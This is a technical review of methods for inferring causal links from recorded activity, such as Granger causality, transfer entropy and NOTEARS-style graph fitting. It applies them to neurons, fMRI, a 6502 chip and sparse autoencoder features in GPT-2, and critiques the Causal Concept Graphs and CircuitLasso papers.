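Recordings of brains and chips have a time axis, and Granger causality makes use of it. A "Granger-causes" B if A's past improves the prediction of B beyond what B's own past allows. An analyst predicts B by linear regression, once from B's past alone and once from the pasts of both signals, and computes

G(A→B) = log (error variance without A / error variance with A).

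Transfer entropy replaces the regression with probabilities, so it can also detect nonlinear influences:

T(A→B) = average of log [ p(next B | pasts of A and B) / p(next B | past of B) ].

In an invented example, A is a fresh coin toss at every step, and B copies A's previous value correctly nine times in ten. B's own past doesn't help predict its next value, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing A's past too reduces this to 0.47 bits, so the transfer entropy from A to B is 0.53 bits. The transfer entropy from B to A is zero, because a fresh toss is unpredictable.

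Both measures are based on prediction, so A can Granger-cause B without affecting it, just as a barometer predicts a storm without causing it. The opposite error occurs if A alternates between 0 and 1 and B copies it. B's own past then predicts B perfectly, so both measures are zero even though A drives B.

### A chip that boots Donkey Kong

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They used a simulator to track the state of all 3,510 transistors while the chip booted the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

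For the Granger analysis, the researchers imitated an electrode that picks up the combined activity of many neurons by adding up the transistor switching around each of five places on the chip and smoothing the result over time. Two of the places were in the decoder, which turns instructions into control signals. The others were in the status bits, the registers (which hold working values) and the accumulator (which holds the results of arithmetic). For each game, they cut the recording into 100 one-millisecond pieces and predicted each region's activity from the previous 20 time steps. They used conditional Granger causality, in which both predictions also include the past activity of the other recorded regions.

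| Inferred from activity | In the actual chip |
|---|---|
| The decoder affects the status bits | Correct |
| The decoder affects the registers | Correct |
| The registers affect the accumulator | Correct |
| The two parts of the decoder communicate (Donkey Kong) | Wrong, they work independently |
| The accumulator doesn't affect the registers (Pitfall) | Wrong, it does |

Jonas and Kording conclude that the method gives limited insight into how the processor works. They don't say what caused the errors, but several properties of the chip could have. A clock drives every region and wasn't among the five signals, so it could have created false links. The chip is also deterministic and was only booting, so a region's own past may have predicted its activity so well that another region's past could improve the prediction only slightly.

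They also intervened by forcing each transistor on in turn, which stopped all three games in 1,560 cases and exactly one game in 186. Each of those 186 transistors is upstream of one game's picture and not of the others', at least during booting. But the transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that aren't specific to any game, so it would be wrong to call any of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". An intervention can therefore establish that a component is upstream of something without explaining what the component does.

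### Neurons that gave away their wiring

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2021) got far better results from pairwise measures in *Quantitative relations among causality measures with applications to nonlinear pulse-output network reconstruction*. They simulated 100 neurons, all excitatory (each makes the neurons it connects to more likely to fire), with a 25 percent chance of a connection from any neuron to any other. They then computed Granger causality, transfer entropy and two simpler measures for every pair in each direction. All four reached an AUC of 1, so every real connection scored higher than every absent one. Recording only 20 of the 100 neurons gave the same result.

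A method gets an AUC of 1 only if it identifies both the links and their directions correctly. In a network this dense, a method that found every linked pair but guessed the directions would get about 0.88.

Several conditions made the task easy:

- **Fast sampling.** Tian and colleagues recorded every 0.5 milliseconds, and one neuron's effect on another peaked after about 3 milliseconds. The cause therefore appeared in the record six samples before the effect.
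- **Independent drive.** Each neuron received its own random input, which supplied the independent noise that signals from a single forward pass lack.
- **Pulse-like signals.** The record contained only spikes, which are brief and rare. A neuron's recent past therefore says little about whether it is about to spike, and even a simple correlation with a time delay recovered the wiring.
- **Weak connections.** One spike changed another neuron's chance of firing by less than 0.01. If Y affects X only through W, the two changes multiply, so the indirect effect is below 0.0001 and easy to tell from a direct one.

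Performance fell when Tian and colleagues relaxed some of these conditions:

| Simulated network | AUC, whole record | AUC, without synchronised periods |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons firing in synchrony | above 0.88 | above 0.99 |
| Moderately correlated inputs | above 0.88 | above 0.99 |
| Excitatory and inhibitory neurons | above 0.71 | above 0.99 |

If these networks were as dense as the original, the scores in the middle column are too low to show that the measures found the directions. Tian and colleagues also report values above 0.97 for recordings from mouse brains, but this isn't an independent test. Nobody knew the true wiring, so they estimated it from the distribution of the scores themselves.

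The accuracy of inferred wiring also depends on the conditions in other simulations. *Reconstruction of recurrent synaptic connectivity of thousands of neurons* fits one statistical model to all the spikes of 1,000 neurons and misclassifies fewer than 1 percent of connections under ideal conditions. In *Network reconstruction from calcium imaging data of spontaneously bursting neuronal activity*, Stetter, Orlandi and colleagues (2013) simulated calcium imaging, a common way of filming neurons, and found that transfer entropy matched the wiring very well in one particular regime of activity. The inferred influences changed with the regime, although the wiring stayed the same.

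### Strong feedback creates false connections

The neurons of Tian and colleagues affected one another weakly. Das and Fiete instead studied networks with strong feedback, in which activity is highly correlated. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) explains that inference from activity in such networks typically finds connections that don't exist, even if the record includes every neuron. The errors arise when the statistical model doesn't match how the network works, a mismatch the lab considers inevitable in practice.

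An invented example without feedback shows how a mismatch can do this. X is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and A and B both equal X². An analyst who adjusts for X with a straight line removes nothing, because X is uncorrelated with its square. A and B still match perfectly after the adjustment. They therefore appear directly linked even though their common cause, X, was recorded, and more data would only make the analyst more confident in this false link.

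Fiete Lab's *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution* (2020) also describes the bias as independent of the amount of data. As a remedy, it suggests suppressing the network with a simple input and recording its activity while it is far from equilibrium. Suppressing the network is an intervention, though a much cruder one than overwriting a single neuron.

More recently, *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* examined a different source of error, unrecorded shared variation. In models that estimate connections together with responses to outside stimuli, it also found that stronger coupling makes the errors worse. Srinivasan and Stevens (2011), in *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study*, discuss a result by Kispersky and colleagues in which Granger causality failed because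 of the backup mechanisms that keep a neural circuit working when its properties change.

### Brain scans, where links are easier to find than directions

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow neural activity by seconds. Smith and colleagues simulated these recordings for 28 combinations of network and recording conditions and compared many methods for inferring the network's links. FMRIB's *NetSim*, the Oxford group's summary of the study, reports that several methods detected links with high sensitivity, but that the links' direction was harder to infer and methods based on time lags did very poorly.

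The simulator's timings explain the poor results. *Estimating feedforward and feedback effective connections from fMRI time series* (Sanchez-Romero, Ramsey and colleagues, 2019) describes the simulator. One region affects another after about 50 milliseconds, but the original simulations mostly took one sample every 3 seconds. The delay of the blood response also varies between regions, with a standard deviation of half a second. If these delays are independent and normally distributed, the driven region's blood response comes first in about 47 percent of pairs.

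Sources disagree about how well the methods infer direction. FMRIB calls Patel's τ "reasonably successful", while Sanchez-Romero and colleagues say no method in the study was useful for this. Patel's τ treats the region that is active more often as upstream, but a difference in rates is weak evidence of cause. *A Functional Data Method for Causal Dynamic Network Modeling of Task-Related fMRI* reports an AUC of 0.55 for Patel's τ, close to chance, on the simulated data with 50 regions.

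The same paper reports 0.95 for its own model, but this is little evidence that the model gets directions right. If 50 regions had 60 one-way links, a method that found every link but guessed every direction would get 0.99, because the many pairs with no link dominate the score.

Sanchez-Romero and colleagues measured direction separately, using the same simulator. For several methods, more than 80 percent of the inferred arrows were correct, averaged over their simulations. Their own two methods also recovered more than 80 percent of the true arrows. Both rely on the data being non-Gaussian, as LiNGAM does. They had more information to use than the methods in the original study, because Sanchez-Romero and colleagues sampled every 1.2 seconds, joined ten sessions and used a filter that preserved the data's non-Gaussian shape. FMRIB later corrected an overly aggressive filter in two of the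 original simulations, and LiNGAM and Patel's τ became somewhat better at inferring direction.

A ranking from simulations may not hold for real brains. *Increasing robustness of pairwise methods for effective connectivity in magnetic resonance imaging* describes a study of epileptic rats in which electrodes showed the true flow of activity. Patel's τ did no better than chance in these rats, but Granger causality gave the right directions for the group after the researchers corrected for the delayed blood response.

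### Tokens as time steps

A log of a language model has two of the properties that helped with spiking neurons. It can include every token, so no step falls between samples. Sparse autoencoder features are also zero most of the time, like spikes. But the same text drives all the features, and one feature can largely determine another. In a two-step chain where each feature changes the next one's chance of being on by 0.9, the first changes the third's by 0.81, which is hard to distinguish from a direct effect.

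Token positions can serve as the time axis for Granger causality. Later positions can't influence earlier ones, so the method would only have to identify which of the possible forward influences occur. Even this is difficult with human-written text. Suppose one feature responds to the word "either" and another to the word "or", and both read only the current token. Past activity of the "either" feature helps predict the "or" feature because people often write "or" after "either", but overwriting the "either" feature wouldn't change the "or" feature.

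Layers are a separate problem, because all layers at one token share the same time step. Suppose feature B in layer 8 copies feature A in layer 5 at the same token, and A keeps its previous value at 90 percent of tokens and switches at the rest. B's past is identical to A's past, so neither feature's past improves a prediction of the other that already uses the other's own past, and Granger causality is zero in both directions.

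A small reading error can make the analysis give a wrong answer. If the probe for A misreads 10 percent of tokens, B's previous value predicts the recorded A correctly 82 percent of the time, while the recorded A's own previous value does so only 76 percent of the time. B's past therefore improves the prediction of A, but the recorded A adds nothing to the prediction of B, so the analysis wrongly gives B as the driver of A.

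An analyst could treat layer number as time instead, but that assumes the order in advance. It also gives only a few dozen steps per token, and each step has different weights, whereas the usual regression assumes the same rule at every step.

In *Attention for Causal Relationship Discovery from Biological Neural Dynamics* (2023), Lu, Tabassum and colleagues trained transformers to forecast the voltages of neurons in 160 simulated networks. The attention weights matched the true connections about as well as Granger causality did in networks of 5 or 10 neurons, and better in networks of 20 or 40. This required a transformer designed to keep each neuron's history separate until the attention step that the researchers analysed. In an ordinary language model, the residual stream mixes many features at each position, so an attention weight between two positions doesn't show which feature influenced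 which.

### Brain-connectivity measures on attention heads

Each attention step in a transformer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. *Transformer Connectomics* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) applied two measures from brain research to these heads.

Li and colleagues measure functional connectivity by recording the size of each head's output at every token and correlating these series between heads. In their preferred version, they first remove the part that the overall size of the residual stream can explain, since all heads in a layer read from that stream. The correlations compare heads at the same token, with no time lag, and are the same in both directions. Shuffling the recorded tokens in the same way for every head would not change them. Li and colleagues call this measure "correlational, not causal".

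Their other measure, structural connectivity, does have arrows, but it is computed from the weights, without using activity. It measures how strongly one head's output could feed into a later head's input. The arrows always point from lower layers to higher ones because the architecture runs the layers in that order. Li and colleagues note that a strong path may go unused on a given input.

The correlations do contain information about which heads work together. In Llama-3.1-8B, pairs of heads that share some of their weights were about twice as strongly correlated as other pairs in the same layer (0.36 against 0.18). In GPT-2 Small, Li and colleagues grouped the heads by correlation and compared the groups with the seven roles that earlier researchers had assigned to 26 heads through interventions. The agreement score was 0.37 to 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.05 for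 a network with random weights and about 0.17 when they shuffled the roles.

But the correlations are a poor guide to the paths between heads. Across all pairs of heads in different layers, the correlation between path strength and correlation in activity was −0.03 in GPT-2 Small and 0.075 in Llama-3.1-8B. The relation was stronger within some parts of the networks, reaching 0.20 in the middle and late layers of GPT-2 Small.

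## Causal Concept Graphs, with arrows among features of one GPT-2 layer

Li and colleagues did not assign directions to the correlations they found between attention heads. In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) try to infer directions from similar data, collected without intervening on the model. They fit a directed graph to sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 Medium, an older 24-layer model, and treat an arrow from one feature to another as a causal dependency between two concepts.

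### From questions to a graph

The method has four steps:

1. Run GPT-2 on 300 questions and record the residual stream at layer 12.
2. Average the vectors over all the tokens of each question, which leaves one vector of 1,024 numbers per question.
3. Train a sparse autoencoder with 256 features to rebuild each average vector from its 13 strongest features.
4. Take the 64 features that are active most often and fit a graph to them.

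Meherab and colleagues did this separately for three sets of questions: ARC-Challenge (science), StrategyQA (questions with unstated steps) and LogiQA (logic). Each graph is a table of weights, W, which predicts every feature as a weighted sum of the others. The fit minimises

squared prediction error + 0.02 × (sum of the absolute weights) + 0.05 × h(W).

The second term pushes weak weights towards zero. The third, h, penalises loops such as A → B → A. The finished graphs have 226 to 260 arrows, about 6 percent of those possible.

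### Searching for a graph by gradient descent

There are far too many possible graphs on 64 features to score them one by one. Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, found a way around this by measuring loops with a smooth function:

h(W) = tr(e^(W∘W)) − d.

Here W∘W is the table with every weight squared, d is the number of variables, and tr adds up the diagonal. The k-th power of W∘W has a nonzero entry on its diagonal only if some path of k arrows returns to its start. The exponential combines all the powers, so h is zero exactly when the graph has no loops. Because h changes smoothly with the weights, ordinary gradient methods can reduce the prediction error and the loops at the same time.

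Meherab and colleagues attribute this function to a later method, DAGMA, but *DAGMA* (Bello, Aragam and Ravikumar, 2022) credits it to Zheng and colleagues and replaces it with a log-determinant, which runs about ten times faster. The choice of function probably matters less than how strictly it is enforced. Zheng and colleagues reduce h to around 0.00000001 and then delete the weak weights. Meherab and colleagues stop at about 0.0005, which they call effectively zero. But if two features predict each other with a weight of 0.15 in each direction, h is (0.15 × 0.15)², which is also about 0.0005. When they compute their score, they count any weight above 0.01 as an arrow, so the graphs may still contain loops, in which no feature comes first.

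### An ablation that never touches GPT-2

To test the graphs, Meherab and colleagues introduce a "Causal Fidelity Score". They pick 20 features, pair each with a random one, and compare how much "ablating" each feature (setting it to zero) changes the features its arrows point to. The score is the average ratio, with each ratio capped at 10. The table gives averages over the three datasets and five random seeds.

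| Method | Features it picks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Causal Concept Graphs | Most outgoing arrows | 5.65 |
| "ROME-style" tracing | Largest variance | 3.38 |
| Autoencoder only | Strongest activation | 2.48 |
| Random | Random | 1.03 |

The ablation takes place in the fitted regression. Setting feature i to zero there changes the prediction for feature j by the weight of the arrow times i's activation. The measured effect of i is therefore

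(average weight of its outgoing arrows) × (its total activation over the 300 questions).

Anyone with the fitted weights and the original log can compute this score without running GPT-2 again. If the regression has an arrow backwards, the score attributes influence to the wrong feature. Suppose GPT-2 computes Y from X, but the fit draws the arrow from Y to X. Ablating Y in the regression then changes the predicted X, while ablating X changes nothing, so Y gets the higher score.

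The formula is also biased toward the winning method, which picks features by their outgoing arrows and is then scored on the effects of those arrows. The two middle methods probably do better than chance because strong or variable features tend to have a larger total activation.

A feature with no outgoing arrows has an effect of zero, so almost any comparison with it reaches the cap of 10. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that many ratios reached the cap. If half of the random features had no outgoing arrows, a method could score 5.65 with a ratio of only 1.3 on the other half. Meherab and colleagues argue that the cap makes their score a conservative lower bound, but suggest a cleaner test that draws random features only from those with at least one outgoing arrow.

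The random baseline is hard to explain. A random pair of features should also reach the cap whenever only the second feature has no outgoing arrows. If half of the features had no outgoing arrows and the rest had equal effects, the random score would be 2.75. The reported random score is 1.032 ± 0.034 on all three datasets, which suggests that this score doesn't depend on the graphs.

The advantage over each baseline is statistically significant (p < 0.0001), but this only shows that it is consistent across the 15 runs, which reuse the same three sets of 300 questions for training and testing. None of the baselines intervenes on GPT-2 either. The ROME baseline only ranks features by variance, as Meherab and colleagues point out, whereas the original ROME method corrupts a model's input and restores internal states to see which ones matter.

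### Features that can't act on one another

Within one forward pass, a layer can influence only later layers, so none of the 64 features recorded at layer 12 influences another, and the correct causal graph among them has no arrows.

The averaging also removes the order of the tokens. It happens before the autoencoder extracts any features, so the features describe an average vector that GPT-2 never uses. The log doesn't contain reasoning steps in the usual sense either. The questions average 23 words in ARC-Challenge and 10 in StrategyQA, and Meherab and colleagues don't describe having the model write out any reasoning.

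The features can still be related, mostly because they have common causes in the question and the earlier layers. A question about the Moon's orbit might activate one feature for astronomy and another for periods of time. A probe could also perfectly distinguish the three kinds of question using the features, but Meherab and colleagues warn that this may reflect the prompts' format. Format could be a confounder within each dataset too.

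Some associations might reflect real influence in earlier layers. Suppose feature A appears at layer 6 and helps to produce feature B at layer 10, and both persist to layer 12. They would then be associated at layer 12, but the data from that layer wouldn't show which came first.

Keeping exactly 13 features can create dependence where GPT-2 has none. For example, if only the strongest of three features with independent strengths is kept, and each is kept a third of the time, any two of them have a correlation of −1/2, because one being on forces the other off. This effect is weaker in a large dictionary. With 256 equally common features, the average correlation is −1/255, which is too small to detect with 300 questions. But the effect could be much stronger between features that respond to the same questions and are often close to the cut-off.

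The regression may also add links. Meherab and colleagues write it without a constant term and don't mention subtracting each feature's average. Suppose two unrelated features each have strength 1 in 20 percent of questions and 0 in the rest. The best prediction of one from the other without a constant then has a weight of 0.2, twenty times the threshold for an arrow. The 0.02 penalty and the other 62 features would change this number, but the regression can still produce an arrow between features with no real association.

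The autoencoder's training also makes the graph harder to infer. It penalizes covariance between features to make them more distinct, so the regression can use only the association that is left.

### Least squares draws arrows from low variance to high

The no-loops penalty discourages two associated features from predicting each other, so the fit tends to choose one direction. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, show what decides this choice for two variables. A variable with no incoming arrow has nothing to predict it, so its whole variance counts as error. The total error for X → Y is therefore

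variance of X + variance of Y that X can't explain.

Take the earlier system Y = X + N, where X and N are independent and have mean 0 and variance 1. The table gives the total error for three ways of recording the same data:

| Recording | X → Y | Y → X | Chosen arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| As computed | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | X → Y, correct |
| X doubled | 4 + 1 = 5 | 2 + 2 = 4 | Y → X, wrong |
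| Both with variance 1 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | Tie |

Doubling the recorded X changes nothing about how the system works, just as switching from metres to feet doesn't change a mountain. But it reverses the arrow. In general, if r is the correlation, the total for X → Y minus the total for Y → X is

r² × (variance of X − variance of Y).

Least squares therefore always draws the arrow from the variable with the smaller variance to the one with the larger. For a pair of variables, the penalty on absolute weights reduces the benefit of an arrow in either direction and can remove the arrow entirely, but it doesn't reverse it.

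For on/off signals, the earlier rule, which compares only prediction errors, does the opposite and identifies the signal with the larger variance as the cause. The two rules give opposite causal directions for every pair of correlated on/off signals with different variances, although both use squared errors on the same data.

The scale of an autoencoder feature is partly a matter of convention. Doubling a feature's recorded strength and halving the vector it adds to the reconstruction leaves the rebuilt activations unchanged, but it could reverse the arrows. Meherab and colleagues don't mention standardising the features before fitting the graph. If they used the raw strengths without subtracting the averages, the fit depends on each feature's average square instead of its variance, and it tends to put rare or weak features upstream of common or strong ones.

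### Why the approach worked in simulations

Zheng and colleagues recovered simulated graphs very accurately with the same kind of fit. Reisach and colleagues attribute much of this accuracy to how researchers usually generate the test data. Each variable combines variation from its causes with noise of its own, and most of the randomly chosen weights are above 1 in absolute value, which amplifies the variation from the causes. Variance therefore tends to increase from causes to effects.

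Reisach and colleagues measure the agreement between the two orders by varsortability, the share of causal paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. It averaged above 0.94 in their simulations, where chance is 0.5. A crude method, which sorts the variables by variance and regresses each on the earlier ones, did about as well as the method of Zheng and colleagues. Both methods did far worse on standardised data.

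Real data may not have this pattern. Varsortability was only 0.57 in a well-known set of protein measurements. Zheng and colleagues had tried their method on the same proteins, and their graph differed from the accepted network in 22 places. A graph with no arrows would have differed in only 20, because the accepted network has 20 links.

Ng, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization*, dispute part of this explanation. They agree that least squares follows the variances for two variables, but construct a three-variable system in which the variances rise along the causal order and least squares still chooses a wrong graph. In their account, least squares works when all the noise terms have nearly equal variance. In the example above, X and N both have variance 1, but doubling X makes the ratio of their variances 4 to 1. In simulated graphs with 50 variables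 and about four links per variable, standardising made the largest noise variance roughly 2,000 times the smallest. Under either explanation, the arrows depend on scale, and nothing suggests that autoencoder features have equal noise.

DAGMA has the same weakness. Deng, Bello and colleagues (2024), a group that includes all three of DAGMA's developers, found in *Markov Equivalence and Consistency in Differentiable Structure Learning* that on standardised data it did no better than a graph with no arrows. Reisach, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs*, also found it competitive only on unstandardised data.

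Deng and colleagues propose replacing least squares with a likelihood score that allows each variable its own noise variance. For Gaussian data, rescaling the variables then doesn't change the best graph. But the score identifies only a class of equivalent graphs, so it can't determine the direction between a single pair of variables. For linear Gaussian data this is correct, since both directions fit equally well.

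In the time-series tests of *Composable Causality* (2026), standardising cut the accuracy of sorting by variance from 1.00 to 0.44 in one case, but overall performance stayed well above chance, partly because the time order already determined many of the arrows.

*Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (2026) defends the use of variance. It cites evidence that variances do match the causal order in some real data, and suggests that researchers could state this openly as an assumption. The assumption might be reasonable across the layers of a transformer, where each layer adds to what came before. But the features within layer 12 have no causal order for their variances to match.

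### Using the links without the arrows

Meherab and colleagues list several limitations. Their regression is linear, although GPT-2 isn't. They use one layer of one model, while reasoning probably spans many layers. Their baselines are simplified versions of the originals. They also warn against over-interpreting the graphs, which they call "partial evidence". They don't discuss how scale affects the arrows, or that features in the same layer can't influence one another. A nonlinear regression at layer 12 wouldn't fix the second problem.

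The links could still be useful for showing which features tend to be active together. In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) treat association and direction separately. For two features in the same layer, they divide the number of sentences in which both are active by the number in which at least one is. The result is the same whichever feature comes first, so the link has no arrow. They draw arrows only from features in layer 20 to features in layer 21, using a transcoder, a sparse network that stands in for the computation between the two layers.

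An association doesn't predict what an intervention will do. In an example from Guo, Li and Chen (2026), *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a statistical method ranked first barely changed this probability, while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues also prove, more generally, that two models could behave identically on all natural prompts but respond differently to an intervention, because natural prompts vary a model's activations in only some directions and an intervention can push them in a new one.

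Gradients are a much better guide because they use the model's own computation. One backward pass per prompt estimates how the output would respond to a small change in any feature. In tests on four pairs of models and autoencoders, including GPT-2, these estimates had the right sign for 91 to 97 percent of the single-feature removals that had any effect. A linear probe was right for only 17 to 35 percent, probably in part because it read only the last token and so predicted no change for features active elsewhere. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) takes a similar approach to links between features, placing autoencoders throughout every layer of a small model, Pythia-70M, and estimating causal effects in the model itself.

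The same approach could work for a link from the GPT-2 graphs. An investigator would remove one of the linked features at layer 12 and measure the other at a later layer, preferably with autoencoders trained on single tokens instead of averages. With 64 features and 300 questions, testing every feature takes only 19,200 runs of a small model, so no graph is needed to choose which features to test first. A graph would save more work in a dictionary like that of Winnicki and colleagues, where about 65,000 features in one layer form more than two billion pairs.

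## CircuitLasso, with links from regression and order from the architecture

Meherab and colleagues tried to learn causal directions among features that had no causal order. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, also work from passive recordings, but they compare components at different depths. Their method, CircuitLasso, uses regression only to determine which links exist and takes each link's direction from the architecture.

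### Regressing each component on the earlier ones

The components can be sparse autoencoder features, or the outputs of a layer's attention step and of its MLP, the step that transforms each position separately. The method works as follows:

1. Run the model on a set of prompts and record every component, averaged over tokens.
2. Put the components in the order in which the model computes them, layer by layer, with attention before the MLP.
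3. Predict each component as a weighted sum of earlier ones, and fix every backward weight at zero.
4. Treat the weights that remain as links.

The fit, which statisticians call the lasso, minimises

½ × squared prediction error + λ × (sum of the absolute weights).

A larger λ removes more of the weak links. No penalty for loops is needed, because links that only point forwards can't form one.

Reisach and colleagues criticize least squares for drawing arrows from low-variance variables to high-variance ones. Yin and colleagues argue that this criticism doesn't apply here because the data don't determine the order. They are right about direction, but scale can still affect which links appear. Suppose λ is 1 and X is the only predictor, scaled so that its squares add up to 1. The fit then keeps a link to Y only if the sum of X times Y over the prompts exceeds 1 in absolute value. If the sum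 is 0.6, there is no link, but doubling Y raises the sum to 1.2 and creates one. Yin and colleagues rescale the predictors but don't mention rescaling the targets.

The main advantage of CircuitLasso is that it takes less computation than testing links by intervention. In GPT-2 Small, the autoencoders have 32,768 features per layer, which allows more than a billion links between two neighbouring layers. Testing each one by intervention would be impractical.

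### Small transformers with known circuits

To check the links, Yin and colleagues used *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 86 small transformers with known circuits, meaning the components and links that carry out each model's task. For most of them, Gupta and colleagues first compiled a short program into a transformer. The compiled weights are unrealistic, mostly zeros, so they trained a more ordinary transformer to imitate the compiled one. During training, they replaced a component's activation with its value from another input, made the same swap in the compiled model, and penalised any difference between the two outputs. They also swapped activations outside the circuit and penalised any change in the output.

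Yin and colleagues compared CircuitLasso with two other methods on 16 of these models and on one that picks the right name to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The other two methods approximate patching, which replaces an activation with its value from another prompt and measures the effect. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates these effects from gradients, and EAP-ig averages the gradients over several points between the two activations. The structural error is the number of missed links plus the number of false ones.

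| Method | Mean error, 17 tasks | Mean runtime (seconds) | Missed links, 16 tasks | False links, 16 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 | 1.90 | 0.44 |
| EAP-ig | 2.98 | 49.1 | 1.65 | 0.54 |
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 | 2.23 | 0.85 |

CircuitLasso is about as accurate as EAP-ig and three times as fast. A nonlinear version had a slightly lower mean error (2.84) than the linear one but took 3.7 times as long.

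These errors look small partly because the circuits are small. The 16 models have 53 links in total, so a graph with no links would have a mean error of 3.3, compared with 2.35 for CircuitLasso on the same models. On average, CircuitLasso found about 40 percent of a circuit's links. Nine of the circuits have only two links, and it found one link in seven of these and none in the other two. The published averages imply about 16 errors on the name task for both CircuitLasso and EAP-ig, and about 12 for EAP, the least accurate method overall.

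The test doesn't measure whether a method can infer direction, because the architecture already supplies it.

It also provides only limited evidence about large models. Gupta and colleagues describe their models as very small, with one task each, and argue that a method that fails on them will also fail on large models. Success on them doesn't imply success on large models, however. The training makes components outside the circuit constant on the task's inputs, so a regression can't link to them, but a large language model has many components that vary with the prompt without affecting the behaviour under study.

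The comparison may also favour CircuitLasso. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their models and suggest that these may explain why plain EAP does badly on those models. ACDC, a slower method that carries out the interventions, was among the best in Gupta and colleagues' tests, but Yin and colleagues don't include it.

The known circuits and the patching methods are also imperfect standards. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that InterpBench's lists of links can leave out real contributions, so some "false" links may be genuine. They also studied the usual circuit score, which is based on replacing everything outside the circuit and checking whether the output stays the same. On four tasks in pretrained language models, they compared pairs of circuits of equal size from the same search method. In 13 to 24 percent of pairs, depending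 on the method, the circuit with the better score reproduced the model's answers less well.

### An error term that isn't noise

Like LiNGAM, CircuitLasso models each component as a weighted sum of earlier ones plus an error term. But in CircuitLasso the prompt determines every activation, so Yin and colleagues describe the error as "linearization error rather than exogenous noise". It measures how far the model's computation departs from linearity.

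For example, let Y = X², where X is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. The least-squares line is 2X − 1/3, which leaves residuals of 1/3, −2/3 and 1/3. X determines the residual, whereas LiNGAM and the additive noise model require the two to be independent. Yin and colleagues therefore don't rely on the theorems that identify causal direction from noise. If someone mislabelled the layers, CircuitLasso would still produce a graph, but its arrows would follow the wrong labels.

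The weights also depend on the choice of prompts. In the example, the weight from X to Y is 2, but it would be 1 if X were only ever 0 or 1. If X were −1, 0 or 1, the weight would be zero and the method would miss the link, even though X still determines Y. Yin and colleagues argue that a real dependency rarely gives a weight of exactly zero. But the penalty also removes small weights, which may help explain why most of the errors are missed links. The researchers use the weights only to rank links and warn against reading them as the sizes of causal effects.

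### "Eat" before "hunger"

Yin and colleagues also applied CircuitLasso to GPT-2 Small, using 8,551 sentences that linguists had labelled as grammatical or not. They linked the features of each layer to those of the next. In one path, a layer 8 feature for phrases such as "eat food" leads to a layer 9 feature for hunger and thirst, which leads to a layer 10 feature for "ate" and "eat". They point out that the first link seems backwards, because people usually get hungry before they eat.

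But the order of computation can differ from the order of events in the world. A model reading "John ate everything because he was" could use "ate" to predict "hungry", although eating didn't make John hungry. The link is correct if overwriting the "eat" feature changes the "hunger" feature. We can't use common sense about meals to check this link or to confirm the second one, even though the second matches the usual order of events.

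Neither link necessarily means that one feature influences the other, since the same words could activate both. The regression also has about four times as many features as sentences, so many sets of weights can fit the data equally well. Yin and colleagues call one link spurious, between a hunger feature and a feature for words ending in "-self". They attribute it to the two appearing in the same sentences, and their data include "He said that himself was hungry."

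The CircuitLasso paper tested the features by removing them from GPT-2, and its circuits did about as well as those from an intervention-based method. But it tested the links by setting weights to zero in the fitted regression, as Meherab and colleagues had done, and this doesn't show what GPT-2 would do if those links were removed.

The end of each path is also weak. The last regression predicts the linguists' labels rather than GPT-2's output. It correctly labelled 72.8 percent of new sentences, compared with 69.1 percent for a version whose weights were penalised almost to zero.

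### Using a network to learn about scenes

In *Discovering Causal Signals in Images*, Lopez-Paz, Nishihara and colleagues (2016) applied a causal direction method to a network's signals to study the world rather than the network. They trained a classifier on artificial scatter plots to tell which variable was the cause, and it got 79 percent of the Tübingen pairs right. They then gave it pairs of scores from image networks, one for a visual feature and one for an object such as a car. If the object's score looked like the cause, they inferred that the object causes the feature to be in the scene, as a car does with its wheels.

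With no list of true directions to check against, they predicted that features caused by an object, such as wheels, would mostly lie inside its outline. For all 20 kinds of object, when they blacked out the object, the features that looked most like effects changed more on average than those that looked most like causes. They found no such pattern when they used correlation instead of the classifier. A preliminary test on pairs of objects gave results that are harder to interpret, such as "television causes chair".

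Lopez-Paz and colleagues say that the scores have no direct causal relation, because the networks compute them from the pixels. But they also describe training the object network "on top of" the visual features. If the object network takes those features as inputs, every feature is upstream of every object score, including the features that the classifier identified as effects. The classifier's output could then be correct about the scene even if it doesn't match the order of computation.

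### Copies carried through the residual stream

The order of the layers doesn't show which links involve new computation, because a signal computed once can persist in the residual stream through many later layers. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which two features are present over five layers and combine to form a third, which is present in the last three layers. Separate autoencoders for each layer would list 13 features instead of three, and most of the links between them would only show a feature persisting.

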